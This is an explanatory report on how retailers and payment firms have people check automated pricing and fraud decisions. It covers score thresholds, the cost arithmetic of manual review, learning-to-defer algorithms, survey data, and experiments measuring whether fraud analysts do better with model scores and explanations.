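# Human oversight of automated pricing and fraud decisions: who checks, how often, and whether checking works

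## How automated pricing and fraud decisions are made, and where people check them

Online retailers and payment companies use software to set prices and to decide which orders look fraudulent. Both jobs involve far more decisions than staff could make by hand. *Anomaly Detection for an E-commerce Pricing System* (Ramakrishnan and Li, 2019) describes Walmart's pricing algorithm, which calculates prices for tens of millions of products. A card processor has to judge each payment while the customer waits. Companies therefore let the software decide most cases and assign people to check some of them. Human oversight here means that checking. Merchants surveyed for Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* screened 21% of their orders by hand on average, and declined 18% of those.

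Whether the checking works is hard to establish, largely because companies often never learn which of their automated decisions were wrong.

### An order in a fraud system

When a customer orders a television with a credit card, the shop's system collects data about the order and turns them into signals that a statistical model can use. Manapat's talk about the payment company Stripe, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, gives two examples: whether the customer's internet address is in the country that issued the card, and how many transactions on that card failed in the past day. A model trained on earlier payments combines many such signals into a risk score, which estimates how likely the order is to be fraudulent.

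Stripe's scores run from 0 to 99 and PayPal's from 0 to 100. A score of 70 means a 70% chance of fraud only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 70 of every 100 orders with that score are fraudulent. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) warn in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, an account of anti-fraud work by Booking.com staff, that calibration is hard to maintain because fraudsters change their methods and the overall fraud rate can change quickly.

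The score becomes a decision at a threshold. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, sets out the usual arrangement with two of them, a lower threshold λL and an upper threshold λH. For an order with score S:

- if S ≤ λL, the system approves it;
- if λL < S < λH, a person reviews it;
- if S ≥ λH, the system blocks it.

Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* gives default thresholds of 65 for elevated risk and 75 for high risk. Stripe blocks high-risk payments but allows elevated-risk ones, which merchants on some plans can check afterwards in a review queue. The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs the merchant.

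Fraud staff also write rules, which the system has to combine with the models' scores. One example in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* sends every payment above $1,000 on a prepaid card to review, whatever its score. Tax and colleagues explain that rules are still used alongside models because, when investigators spot a new kind of attack, a rule can catch it until the model learns to.

### A product in a pricing system

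A pricing system starts with a forecast. For a pair of shoes, it estimates how many pairs will sell at each possible discount, and an optimiser then picks the discount that best serves the company's aim. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe such a system at the fashion retailer Zalando. For each article it chooses the discount d that gives the highest value of

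LTP(d) + α × NMV(d),

where LTP is long-term profit, NMV is revenue after returns and value-added tax, and α is the weight on revenue. Staff choose α. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10% discount would bring €7,500 in revenue and €5,000 in long-term profit, and a 30% discount €8,800 and €3,800. At α = 0.5 the smaller discount wins, by 8,750 to 8,200. At α = 1.5 the larger one wins, by 17,000 to 16,250. Nothing about the shoes or the forecast has changed between the two results.

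*AIGP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative to the forecast-and-optimise design. In this system at Alibaba, a language model reads sales figures and product reviews, writes out its reasoning and proposes a daily change in the discount.

Before a price goes live, it must pass the guardrails, which are fixed limits that the optimiser may not cross. A shop might forbid any price below half the list price or any daily change above 20%. Alibaba's language model can choose only among changes that business rules allow. *Estimating profitable price bounds for prescriptive price optimization* (2025) explains that a narrow range excludes profitable prices, while a wide one allows unrealistic prices.

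Walmart added another check between calculating a price and publishing it. A detector compares each new price with the item's cost, its past prices and its prices elsewhere. If the price looks abnormal and the possible loss is large, the system holds it back and alerts a category specialist, who corrects the faulty data or enters a price by hand.

### What counts as an error

Fraud systems make two kinds of error. A false decline is a legitimate order, payment or account that the company refuses or blocks as fraudulent. A missed fraud is a fraudulent one that it approves. Deng measures missed fraud as the share of approved orders that are fraudulent, and false declines as the share of blocked orders that are legitimate. A single accuracy figure would not show how often either error occurs. *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* (Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and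 colleagues, 2021), a review of fraud detection in banking, gives the example of a bank where 3% of transactions are fraudulent. A system that approved every transaction would be 97% accurate but would catch no fraud.

Pricing errors are harder to define. The clear cases are malfunctions, such as a price calculated from a mistyped cost. If the price is too low, the shop loses money on each sale, and losses on digital goods such as game codes can mount within minutes. If it is too high, the shop loses sales. Ramakrishnan and Li rank suspect prices by the larger of these two estimated losses, so a small team sees the expensive mistakes first.

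A price can also follow correctly from correct data and still earn less than another price would have. Ma and colleagues note that pricing, unlike mathematics problems, has no definite measure of quality. In the shoe example, each discount is right for some value of α, and a manager who replaces one with the other may be correcting a mistake or may just prefer revenue to profit.

Even when checking for malfunctions, reviewers need to know what counts as an error. In the first two months of Walmart's daily checks, the detector raised 5,205 alerts. Staff resolved 1,625 of them and marked 756 of those as false alarms, so by their count 53.5% of the resolved alerts were real. The developers rechecked 100 of the supposed false alarms and found that about 49% were real errors. The first reviewers had closed alerts where the item's price and cost were correct, but the detector's definition of an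 error also covered a wrong competitor's price in the same record, which could have distorted the item's price later. If the same proportion holds for all 756, the share of real alerts rises to 76.2%.

### Errors that leave no record

Companies usually discover missed fraud late, after the cardholder sees the payment on a statement and disputes it. The bank then takes the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback. Manapat says this can take a week or two, or as long as two months, so the company in his example leaves out the latest 60 days of payments when it trains a model.

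Some fraud is never discovered, so a bank's "not fraudulent" label may only mean that nobody noticed it, as Nesvijevskaia and colleagues point out. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of business tasks for testing AI agents, shows how much fraud can be missed, because its builders know the right answers. In one case, a delivery company's risk engine warned 659 couriers in the first half of a year. It deactivated 203, of whom 199 were stealing orders. Of the 456 it left active, 254 were also stealing, so assuming that an active courier was honest would have been wrong more than half the time.

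False declines are even less well documented. When a system blocks an order, no payment takes place, so no chargeback can follow. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that once a bank has refused to open an account, it can never confirm that the applicant would have committed fraud. An honest customer whose order is blocked may complain or just shop elsewhere. A company that looks only at its own files will see a list of blocked orders but no evidence that any were blocked by mistake. If it trains its next model on those files and treats every blocked order as fraud, the model will learn the old mistakes.

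A company can estimate its false declines by letting through a random sample of the payments it would normally block. Manapat illustrates this with made-up figures. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, and the system would normally block them all. Instead it lets a random 5% through, and 4,000 of those 5,000 payments turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment in the sample represents 20, so the whole group contains an estimated 80,000 fraudulent payments and 20,000 legitimate ones. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50 and went through. The model therefore identified an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and one in five of the payments it would normally block is a false decline. Without the random sample, the company would know only about the 10,000 frauds it missed.

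This costs money, since most of the payments in the experiment are fraudulent. Manapat refines the experiment by letting through many payments that score just above the threshold, where the model is least sure, and very few that score near 100. Each payment let through then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being let through, so one with a chance of 0.2 counts as five. Stripe says it alters the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure its false positive rate, among other things.

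Investigations can mislead in a similar way. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer who investigates only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud, and recommends making the selection partly random.

Even with random checks, a company learns about errors only after a delay. Deng proves that past outcomes alone cannot guarantee today's error rate. Everything the company has observed so far could be consistent with every automated decision today being right, or with every one being wrong. Any guarantee needs an assumption about how fast fraud can change, which someone in the company has to choose.

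Pricing mistakes produce no equivalent of a chargeback. A shop that sold 200 pairs of shoes at €90 does not find out what €70 would have brought in. It can test different prices on some products or in some markets, but these tests compare pricing methods over many sales and rarely show whether a particular price was wrong.

### Where a person can act

People can check a decision before or after it takes effect. Card payments allow both, because a shop can have the bank authorise a payment first and capture it (collect the money) later. Stripe's *Review uncaptured payments* describes the early check, in which the reviewer captures or cancels the payment before any money has moved. The later check is the usual one. According to Stripe's *Review payments*, most payments in the queue have already gone through, and the reviewer can approve or refund them. If the customer disputes the payment first,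 the review closes automatically. A refund doesn't recover goods the shop has already shipped, but holding every doubtful order makes honest customers wait.

Most cases that people review reach them because a score or rule flagged them. The company learns little from these cases about the orders that were not flagged. An audit sample covers those orders too, because it selects decisions for checking whether or not anything looked wrong. In Deng's scheme, an audit adds to the workload only when the software would otherwise have decided the case alone. Reviewers must do this work at once, but the evidence arrives only when the outcome is known.

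The remaining route is an appeal, which the customer must start. Even a successful appeal may come too late to save the sale. A merchant who finds that Stripe has blocked a good customer can add that customer to an allow list. This prevents Stripe from blocking later attempts but does not retry the blocked payment.

### Who does the checking

Job titles differ between companies, and in a small shop one person may do all of this work. The table separates the roles by what each person typically sees and is allowed to change.

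| Role | Sees | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line fraud analyst | One suspicious order, its score and the customer's related payments | The outcome of that order |
| Category or pricing manager | Prices, costs, competitors' prices and sales forecasts | A price or the data behind it; in some firms, the weight on profit against revenue |
| Second reviewer | A case that a colleague has escalated or already judged | The first reviewer's verdict |
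| Quality auditor | A sample of finished decisions, including unflagged ones | The instructions and training that reviewers get |
| Appeals handler | The customer's complaint and any new evidence | The decision against that customer |
| System owner | Overall losses, error rates and workload | Thresholds and guardrails, and whether the system keeps running |

An analyst's verdict on one order can affect others. When a reviewer at a Stripe merchant refunds a payment and reports it as fraud, the card and email address go on the merchant's block list, and the report feeds back into Stripe's models. A mistaken verdict can therefore cause more false declines later. Analysts who write rules can affect even more orders, since one rule may send thousands to review.

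The owner's job is often split between two or more people. Deng has "risk owners" set the error rates the company will tolerate, while an operations manager works out how much automation the evidence and the available reviewers can support. Merchants who use an outside service have less to decide. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* recommends that they choose a general risk setting and leave the individual thresholds to Stripe.

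### Automation bias

All of these people work with a system that has already given an answer or raised no alert. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it. For example, an analyst might refund an order with a score of 80 even though the customer has used the same card and address for five years and has just confirmed the purchase by phone. A pricing manager might also miss an absurd price because no alert came up. Agreeing with the software isn't necessarily bias, since it is sensible to follow a score that is usually right when the analyst has nothing else to go on. To detect the bias, a company needs cases where the software was wrong and the reviewer had the means to see it. On their review screens, PayPal shows the score and the filters that caught the transaction, and Stripe shows the risk factors that mattered most. These reasons can help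 an analyst notice a weak inference, but they can also make a wrong score more convincing. Tax and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether such explanations sometimes bias investigators' decisions.

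## Online merchants' manual review of orders, and where to set the threshold

The Merchant Risk Council, a non-profit association for people who manage online payments and fraud, surveys merchants every year with Visa and Verifi, a Visa company that handles payment disputes. For the 2026 edition, the research firm B2B International questioned 1,278 people in 37 countries in November and December 2025. The results on fraud screening come from the 634 respondents who were fraud specialists.

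### What merchants report

Merchants reported screening 21% of orders by hand, down from 25% in the 2024 edition and 23% in the 2025 edition. Screening by software rose from 51% to 54% between 2024 and 2026. Reviewers declined 18% of the orders they screened, down from 19% a year earlier.

Cost may explain part of the fall in manual work. The share of fraud specialists who ranked cutting the cost of fraud management as their first priority rose from 10% in 2024 to 29% by 2026. Among senior fraud staff, 52% expect spending on staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years. Visa presents this as pressure to "do more with less", though nearly half of them expect to spend more on staff.

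The results for council members, most of them large companies, look very different from those for other companies with online revenue above $50 million.

| Average reported share | All merchants | Council members | Other large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders screened by software | 54% | 83% | 52% |
| Orders screened by hand | 21% | 8% | 22% |
| Hand-screened orders then declined | 18% | 22% | 17% |
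| All orders rejected as suspected fraud | 5.2% | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Accepted orders that proved fraudulent | 3.5% | 0.3% | 4.0% |

Council members review far fewer orders by hand and report much less fraud, but this doesn't show that other firms would do better by reviewing less. Members sell more digital goods, and half of them are in North America. More of their respondents worked in risk and operations, while more of the other firms' respondents were executives and IT staff, who may know the review queue less well. The gap in reported fraud, between 0.3% and 4.0%, seems too wide to be explained by better fraud control alone. The member group is also small, with only 63 fraud specialists, so its averages can jump from year to year. For example, the share of orders that members screened by hand rose from 3% to 8% in a year when the overall share fell.

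### How far to trust the figures

All of these numbers are respondents' own estimates, not counts from order records. The sponsors sell fraud and dispute services, so they have a commercial interest in merchants moving from manual to software screening.

Visa's text is also inconsistent about what the 21% measures. One passage describes it as the share of merchants who screen orders by hand, but the chart, the summary and the survey question all refer to a share of orders, which is the sensible reading. The figure is an average across companies, with small and large ones counted equally, so it isn't the proportion of all online orders that people check.

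The organisers changed the regional mix of the sample in 2026. Europe's share rose by 12 percentage points to 32%, while North America's fell by 9 points to 34%. In 2025, North American merchants reported more manual screening (25% of orders) than European ones (21%), so the new mix would lower the average even if no merchant changed its practice. The effect seems small, since applying the 2026 mix to the 2025 regional averages accounts for only about half a point of the two-point fall in the overall figure. The earlier fall from 25% to 23% came before the mix changed.

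The software figure is harder to interpret. Software usually scores every order before a person sees it, so the figure should be close to 100%. It may be lower because merchants leave many orders unscreened, or because respondents counted each order only once, under the method that decided it.

The estimates of false declines have a similar problem, because the wording of the question, "on eCommerce orders", leaves unclear whether to divide by all orders or only by rejected ones. About 65% of fraud specialists put their company's rate between 2% and 10%. Among council members, 41% gave a rate below 2%, while 44% of the other large firms gave one above 5%. If respondents divided by all orders, a company's false declines could not exceed its total rejections, which average 5.2%. Many of the higher answers are therefore probably shares of rejected orders.

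Reviewers may be responsible for most rejections. If they see 21% of orders and decline 18% of those, they turn down about 3.8% of all orders, while merchants reject 5.2% in total. This estimate is rough because the averages come from very different kinds of companies.

A decline does not show that the reviewer was right, either. Suppose 20 of 100 orders are fraudulent. One reviewer declines 14 of the fraudulent orders and 4 good ones. Another declines 18 orders at random, which would stop about 4 frauds and turn away about 14 good customers. Both reviewers have a decline rate of 18%.

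### Which orders are worth reviewing

An order has probability p of being fraudulent. If the shop approves a fraudulent order, it loses L, so approval costs pL on average. If it turns away a good customer, it loses G, so blocking the order costs (1 − p)G on average. A review costs c in staff time.

With a reviewer who never makes mistakes, c is the only cost. Review is then worthwhile when c is below both pL and (1 − p)G, which is the same as

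c/L < p < 1 − c/G.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is $150, G is $60 and c is $4. The perfect reviewer should then check every order with a fraud probability between about 2.7% and 93%. Below that range, the expected loss from approving an order is less than the cost of reviewing it. Above it, so few orders are good that rescuing them doesn't cover the cost of review.

Real reviewers miss some fraud and turn away some good customers. If a reviewer catches a share d of fraudulent orders and wrongly declines a share f of good ones, the expected cost of a review becomes

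c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fG.

With d = 70% and f = 5%, this comes to 7 + 42p dollars. The table compares it with the two automatic decisions.

| Fraud probability | Cost of approving | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7.50 | $57.00 | $9.10 | Approve |
| 10% | $15.00 | $54.00 | $11.20 | Review |
| 20% | $30.00 | $48.00 | $15.40 | Review |
| 40% | $60.00 | $36.00 | $23.80 | Review |
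| 60% | $90.00 | $24.00 | $32.20 | Block |
| 90% | $135.00 | $6.00 | $44.80 | Block |

This reviewer should see only orders with a fraud probability between about 6.5% and 52%. The upper limit falls a long way because the reviewer approves three in ten fraudulent orders, and most orders near the top of the old range are fraudulent. Faster reviews would barely help, since the upper limit would rise only to about 56% even if reviews cost nothing.

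It is also possible for the band to disappear. Review is worthwhile at some score only if

c < (d − f) × LG/(L + G).

In the example, the right-hand side is about $28, so a $4 review is well worth its cost at some scores. For an order a tenth of the size, with L = $15 and G = $6, the right-hand side is about $2.80, so the same review is not worth its cost at any score. A reviewer who declines good and fraudulent orders equally often (d = f) is never worth the cost.

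Without review, the shop needs a single threshold, at the point where approving and blocking an order cost the same. This is p = G/(L + G), or about 29% in the example. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) use the same relation in reverse in *FiFAR*, a test data set from the fraud-detection company Feedzai. They first choose the threshold at which their model wrongly flags 5% of legitimate bank account applications, a score of 0.051, and then calculate that a missed fraud must count about 19 times as much as a false decline. By the same reasoning, a shop that blocks only orders scoring above 75, Stripe's default, treats a false decline as three times as costly as a missed fraud, if the scores are calibrated and nobody reviews the orders.

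A shop can estimate L from its records by adding up the goods, the bank's fees and the work of handling the dispute, then subtracting whatever it recovers. Merchants in Visa's survey said they won 16.7% of disputes that the bank had coded as fraud. The calculation assumes that the reviewer acts before the goods leave the warehouse, since a later refund saves much less than L.

G is mostly guesswork because it includes the purchases an offended customer would have made later. It also leaves out the customer's own loss, which may be far larger than the bank's when a bank wrongly refuses someone an account.

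### When the team cannot review the whole band

If the band contains more orders than the team can check, the shop should rank them by how much money a review is expected to save, which is the cost of the cheaper automatic decision minus the cost of the review. If some reviews take longer than others, it should rank the orders by expected saving per minute of review.

This ranking can differ sharply from a ranking by risk score. In the example, reviewing an order with a 50% chance of fraud saves only $2, because blocking it would cost $30 and reviewing it costs $28. Reviewing an order with a 20% chance saves $14.60. An order with a 10% chance, but with L and G four times as large, saves $27.20 and should be reviewed first. Order value also matters for the system as a whole. In Deng's tests, keeping the number of errors within a limit did not determine how much money was exposed.

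When all orders are the same size, ranking them by how much a review would save narrows the band from both ends. If the team has time only for reviews that save at least $8, the band shrinks from 6.5–52% to about 14–44%. The shop then makes the cheaper automatic decision on the orders that drop out, approving those below 14% and blocking those above 44%. Approving every order that the team doesn't reach would be a mistake, because some of them are more likely than not to be fraudulent.

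*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, the instant payment network of Brazil's central bank. A Pix transfer is final within seconds, and in 2025 the official recovery procedure returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night while an analyst reviews it. In the simulation, the payment goes through by default if no analyst reviews it in time.

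In the simulation, matching the number of analysts on duty to the arrival of alerts over the day cut the share of alerts that expired unreviewed from 52% to 2%, with no increase in total working hours. This result is for one fixed rule in a simulated system, but a shop with orders waiting for dispatch could make the same comparison from its own records.

Zeimarani and colleagues also simulated halving the team. With full staffing, a rule with fixed thresholds did better than one that accounted for queue length, but this advantage disappeared with half the analysts. An early run suggested that the queue-aware rule would do better at two thirds of full staffing, but ten new runs did not confirm this. A merchant who cuts the review team should therefore recalculate the thresholds. The simulation also depends on assumed costs, including a harm of 50 reais plus 2% of the amount for each legitimate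 payment that the bank blocks.

### Choosing the analyst

The calculation so far has used the same d and f for every analyst, but analysts differ, and one analyst may be good at spotting stolen cards and poor at spotting false identities. "Learning to defer" is a family of algorithms that estimate whether the model or a particular analyst is most likely to be right about each case, and assign the case accordingly. Rejection learning, an older approach, sends people the cases where the model's prediction is least certain and ignores differences between those people.

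Alves and colleagues built the FiFAR dataset to test such methods. It contains a million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, and decisions by 50 simulated analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depends on the details of the application and on the model's score. Some analysts are easily swayed by the score, and some are especially likely to reject older applicants. The designers divided the applications into batches and limited how many each analyst could handle. In some tests, half the analysts were absent.

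The simple method automatically declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, assigned the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until the team reached capacity, and accepted the rest. Two complex methods predicted each analyst's errors and used the predictions to choose an analyst for each case. Each method's error total was the number of missed frauds plus a much smaller penalty for each false decline. The model alone had a total of 918. With a mixed team, the simple method reduced this to between 746 and 768, depending on the staffing conditions, while the complex methods reduced it to between 765 and 790. One possible reason, according to Alves and colleagues, is that the training data held too few frauds to predict which ones an analyst would miss.

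Teams of simulated analysts who were easily swayed by the model's score added the least. Assigning cases to them at random gave a result of about 815, against about 740 for a standard team, even though the two groups had similar error rates on their own. This is probably because the swayed analysts tended to repeat the model's mistakes rather than correct them. That is consistent with automation bias, although the designers had built this tendency into the analysts.

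Feedzai's next method, DeCCaF, did better. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its use with teams of nine simulated analysts. One model estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent. A second uses past decisions to estimate the probability that each analyst would judge it correctly. A solver then considers the whole batch at once, because the best analyst for one case may be needed more elsewhere. It looks for the assignments expected to produce the most correct decisions without exceeding anyone's workload. The training gives costly errors more weight.

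In one scenario, where a missed fraud counted as 1 and a false decline as 0.057, rejecting every flagged application gave a weighted error total of 4.79 per 100 cases. The total was 4.58 when the model decided them all, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with an earlier learning-to-defer method and 3.40 with DeCCaF. Across six scenarios, DeCCaF reduced weighted errors by 8.4% on average, but it did no better than random assignment in the one where false declines counted for very little. These figures exclude analysts' wages because the tests fix how many cases each person handles.

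The newest studies don't test real review teams either. *PixSim* includes analysts and deadlines, but both are simulated. The fraud test in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a useful option by letting the algorithm pay for more information, such as device or identity data, before a case is decided. An analyst deciding whether to phone the customer faces a similar choice. But the three "experts" in this test are statistical models, so the test can't show what a person would do with the extra information.

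A shop that wanted to use DeCCaF would also need the correct answer for every past case, including the ones the analyst declined, so that the method could learn how often each analyst is right. The simulations have these answers because their data are artificial, but a shop's records rarely include them, so the shop could end up rating an analyst highly for declining almost everything.

Assigning cases by algorithm could also be unfair to good analysts. Alves and colleagues point out that the algorithm might send the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, whose measured accuracy would then drop. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare their performance on similar work.

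## Experiments with professional fraud analysts

The simulated review teams used error rates set in advance for each analyst. Two experiments measured the error rates of real analysts and tested whether seeing the model's score and the reasons for it helped them. Both experiments used past orders from one large online retailer, the fraud model the retailer was using, and the same three professional analysts. They found opposite results on whether seeing the score helped.

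### The 2021 experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave the analysts 1,300 orders from the review band, the range of model scores in which a person decides. The retailer's records showed which orders had been fraudulent, and the researchers chose the sample so that about half were. The analysts could approve or decline each order.

The experiment had three stages. For the first 200 orders, the analysts saw only the order data, such as the shipping address, the billing email and the time since the last transaction. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the last 900, they saw the data, the score and an explanation that listed the six features that had affected the score most. Features that pointed towards fraud were in red and the others in green.

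Three methods produced these explanations, each for 300 orders. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of an order, records how the model scores them and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the score among the features according to what each one adds in combination with the others. TreeInterpreter works only on models built from decision trees, as this one was. It follows the order down each tree and records how the prediction changes at every branch.

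| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Good orders declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them 25% faster, but their accuracy fell to about chance. With explanations they did somewhat better than with the score alone, though never as well as with the data alone.

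The evidence for the gain in speed is strong (p < 0.01 on a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, so a few very long reviews have little effect on the result). The evidence for the loss of accuracy is weaker. A chi-squared test gave p = 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time even if the score had no effect. Jesus and colleagues counted this as significant because they had set their limit at 10%, but it would not be significant at the more usual 5%. No explanation changed accuracy significantly compared with the score alone.

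The loss of accuracy is also partly due to chance in sampling. The published percentages are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 orders in the data-only group and 104 among 196 in the score group. The analysts approved more than three quarters of orders, so they were bound to make more mistakes in the group with more fraud. If half of each group had been fraudulent, the same error rates would have given an accuracy of 60% without the score and 53% with it, narrowing the gap by about a third.

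Even at their best, the analysts missed nearly two thirds of the fraud. In the earlier example, where a missed fraud cost $150 and a false decline $60, an analyst with the data-only error rates is worth using only if a review costs less than about $8.60. With the error rates from the score stage, the limit drops to about $2.30, so the $4 review in that example would never pay for itself.

The explanation methods also listed different features for the same order. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared only 53% of their listed features, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 24%. LIME used just 34 of the model's 111 features, and one of them appeared in 90% of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME the least helpful for deciding quickly.

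### The follow-up

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the 2021 experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' ordinary work. Several of the researchers had also worked on the original. A shorter version of the paper appeared at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in 2024. The table lists the changes to the experiment.

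| | 2021 experiment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud in the sample | About 50% | 15%, the real share in the review band |
| Analysts' choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy and error rates | Share of possible revenue lost through errors |
| Explanations | LIME, SHAP, TreeInterpreter | The same three, plus random and irrelevant ones |
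| Orders in each condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | About the explanations only | The same in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

The new measure, "percent dollar regret", gives each error a cost in proportion to the value of the order, v. A missed fraud costs 3v. This covers the refund, the lost goods, the card processor's fee and the risk of attracting more fraud. For a false decline, the researchers assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose later purchases would be worth 3v. The expected cost is therefore 0.5v + 0.1 × 3v = 0.8v. Each legitimate order could bring in 4v, counting those later purchases. Percent dollar regret is then

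(3 × value of missed frauds + 0.8 × value of good orders declined) / (4 × value of all good orders).

An escalated order counted as correctly decided, but added 600 seconds to the analyst's time.

| Shown to the analysts | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Good orders declined | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
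| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time the score made the analysts more accurate (p = 0.03). They declined fewer good customers and caught about as much fraud as before. Regret barely changed, because a missed fraud costs almost four times as much as a false decline of the same value. The researchers varied the assumed costs, setting the penalty for a missed fraud at one to six times the order value, and found no significant difference in regret between conditions under any combination of costs.

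Accuracy is again a poor measure of performance, since approving every order in this sample would have been about 85% accurate, better than the analysts in any condition. If all the orders had been of equal value, approving every one would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue. The analysts lost between 9% and 12%, so their reviews probably saved some revenue.

The gain in speed also needs correcting, because the analysts escalated far fewer orders once they had the score, and each escalation added ten minutes to the total. The drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. Without the added ten minutes, the average review took about 44 seconds with the data alone and 38 seconds with the score. A shop where senior analysts need two minutes for an escalated order would save much less than 28 seconds per order.

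Explanations did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or escalations. Compared with the score alone, TreeInterpreter explanations slowed the analysts by about 14 seconds and SHAP explanations by about 16. Explanations built from irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address, slowed them by 11 seconds.

The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and between 27% and 36% with the real explanations. A company that relied on its reviewers' opinions of the tool would have bought it. In the interviews, one analyst said they ignored explanations that made no sense, while another read each one carefully and checked it against the data. The analysts also wanted to know how reliable an explanation had been on past orders, which the screen didn't show.

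### Which change reversed the result

Because Amarasinghe and colleagues made all the changes together, their experiment cannot show which one mattered. They suggest that the share of fraud, the analysts' prior expectations, and the choice of measure may have mattered. The published error rates allow a partial test. The table applies the same fraud share and costs to both experiments, treating all orders as equal in value and leaving out escalated ones.

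| Recalculated from the error rates | 2021, data only | 2021, with score | Follow-up, data only | Follow-up, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if 50% of orders were fraudulent | 60% | 53% | 65% | 69% |
| Accuracy if 15% were fraudulent | 77% | 72% | 76% | 82% |
| Regret if 15% were fraudulent | 11.6% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

In every row, the analysts did worse with the score than without it in 2021, and better with it in the follow-up. Neither the new cost measure nor the arithmetic effect of less fraud in the sample can therefore explain the reversal, so the analysts must have decided differently. With the score, they caught 25% of the fraud in 2021 and 49% in the follow-up.

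The unusual sample in 2021 may have misled the analysts. People who are used to a queue with 15% fraud will approve too many orders when half are fraudulent, and a middling score may have reassured them further. The option to escalate may also have helped, since it let them avoid deciding the orders they found hardest. They had also done the whole exercise once before. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because the 2021 figure for fraud caught with the score is based on about 100 fraudulent orders.

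The two experiments' findings on explanations differ less than they appear to. Amarasinghe and colleagues write in the AAAI version of their paper that the 2021 experiment found a statistically significant increase in accuracy from explanations. But Jesus and colleagues, who ran that experiment, reported that the increase over the score alone was not significant. Explanations looked useful in 2021 mainly because the analysts had done so badly with the score alone.

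### What three analysts can and cannot show

The score saved analysts time in both experiments, which is the most dependable finding. But the analysts always saw the data alone before they saw the score, so practice could explain some of the gain. The evidence conflicts on whether the score makes decisions better or worse, so a company that wants to know would have to test it on its own queue.

Statistical controls can account for some of the differences between the three analysts. One worked much faster than the other two, but the follow-up still found a saving of about 28 seconds after controlling for the analyst and the value of each order. However, more orders from the same three analysts would not show how others would behave. All three were experienced and worked at one retailer, and new staff, for example, might rely more heavily on the score.

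The follow-up was also too small to detect moderate changes in missed fraud, because each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent orders. The share of fraud caught fell from 49% with the score alone to 38% with SHAP, a difference of about eight orders. That could easily be due to chance, but it could also be a real and expensive loss.

Neither experiment measured automation bias directly. Almost every score in the review band is in the middle of the range, so analysts have little to defer to. Seeded cases, in which the answer is known and the score is clearly wrong, would be a better test. The researchers also treated the retailer's fraud labels as correct, although the labels on refused orders may rest only on an earlier reviewer's opinion.

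### Evidence from other tasks

Experiments on other kinds of decision have involved many more people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the software did alone and how well they did together. To make different tasks comparable, the meta-analysis expresses differences in performance in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

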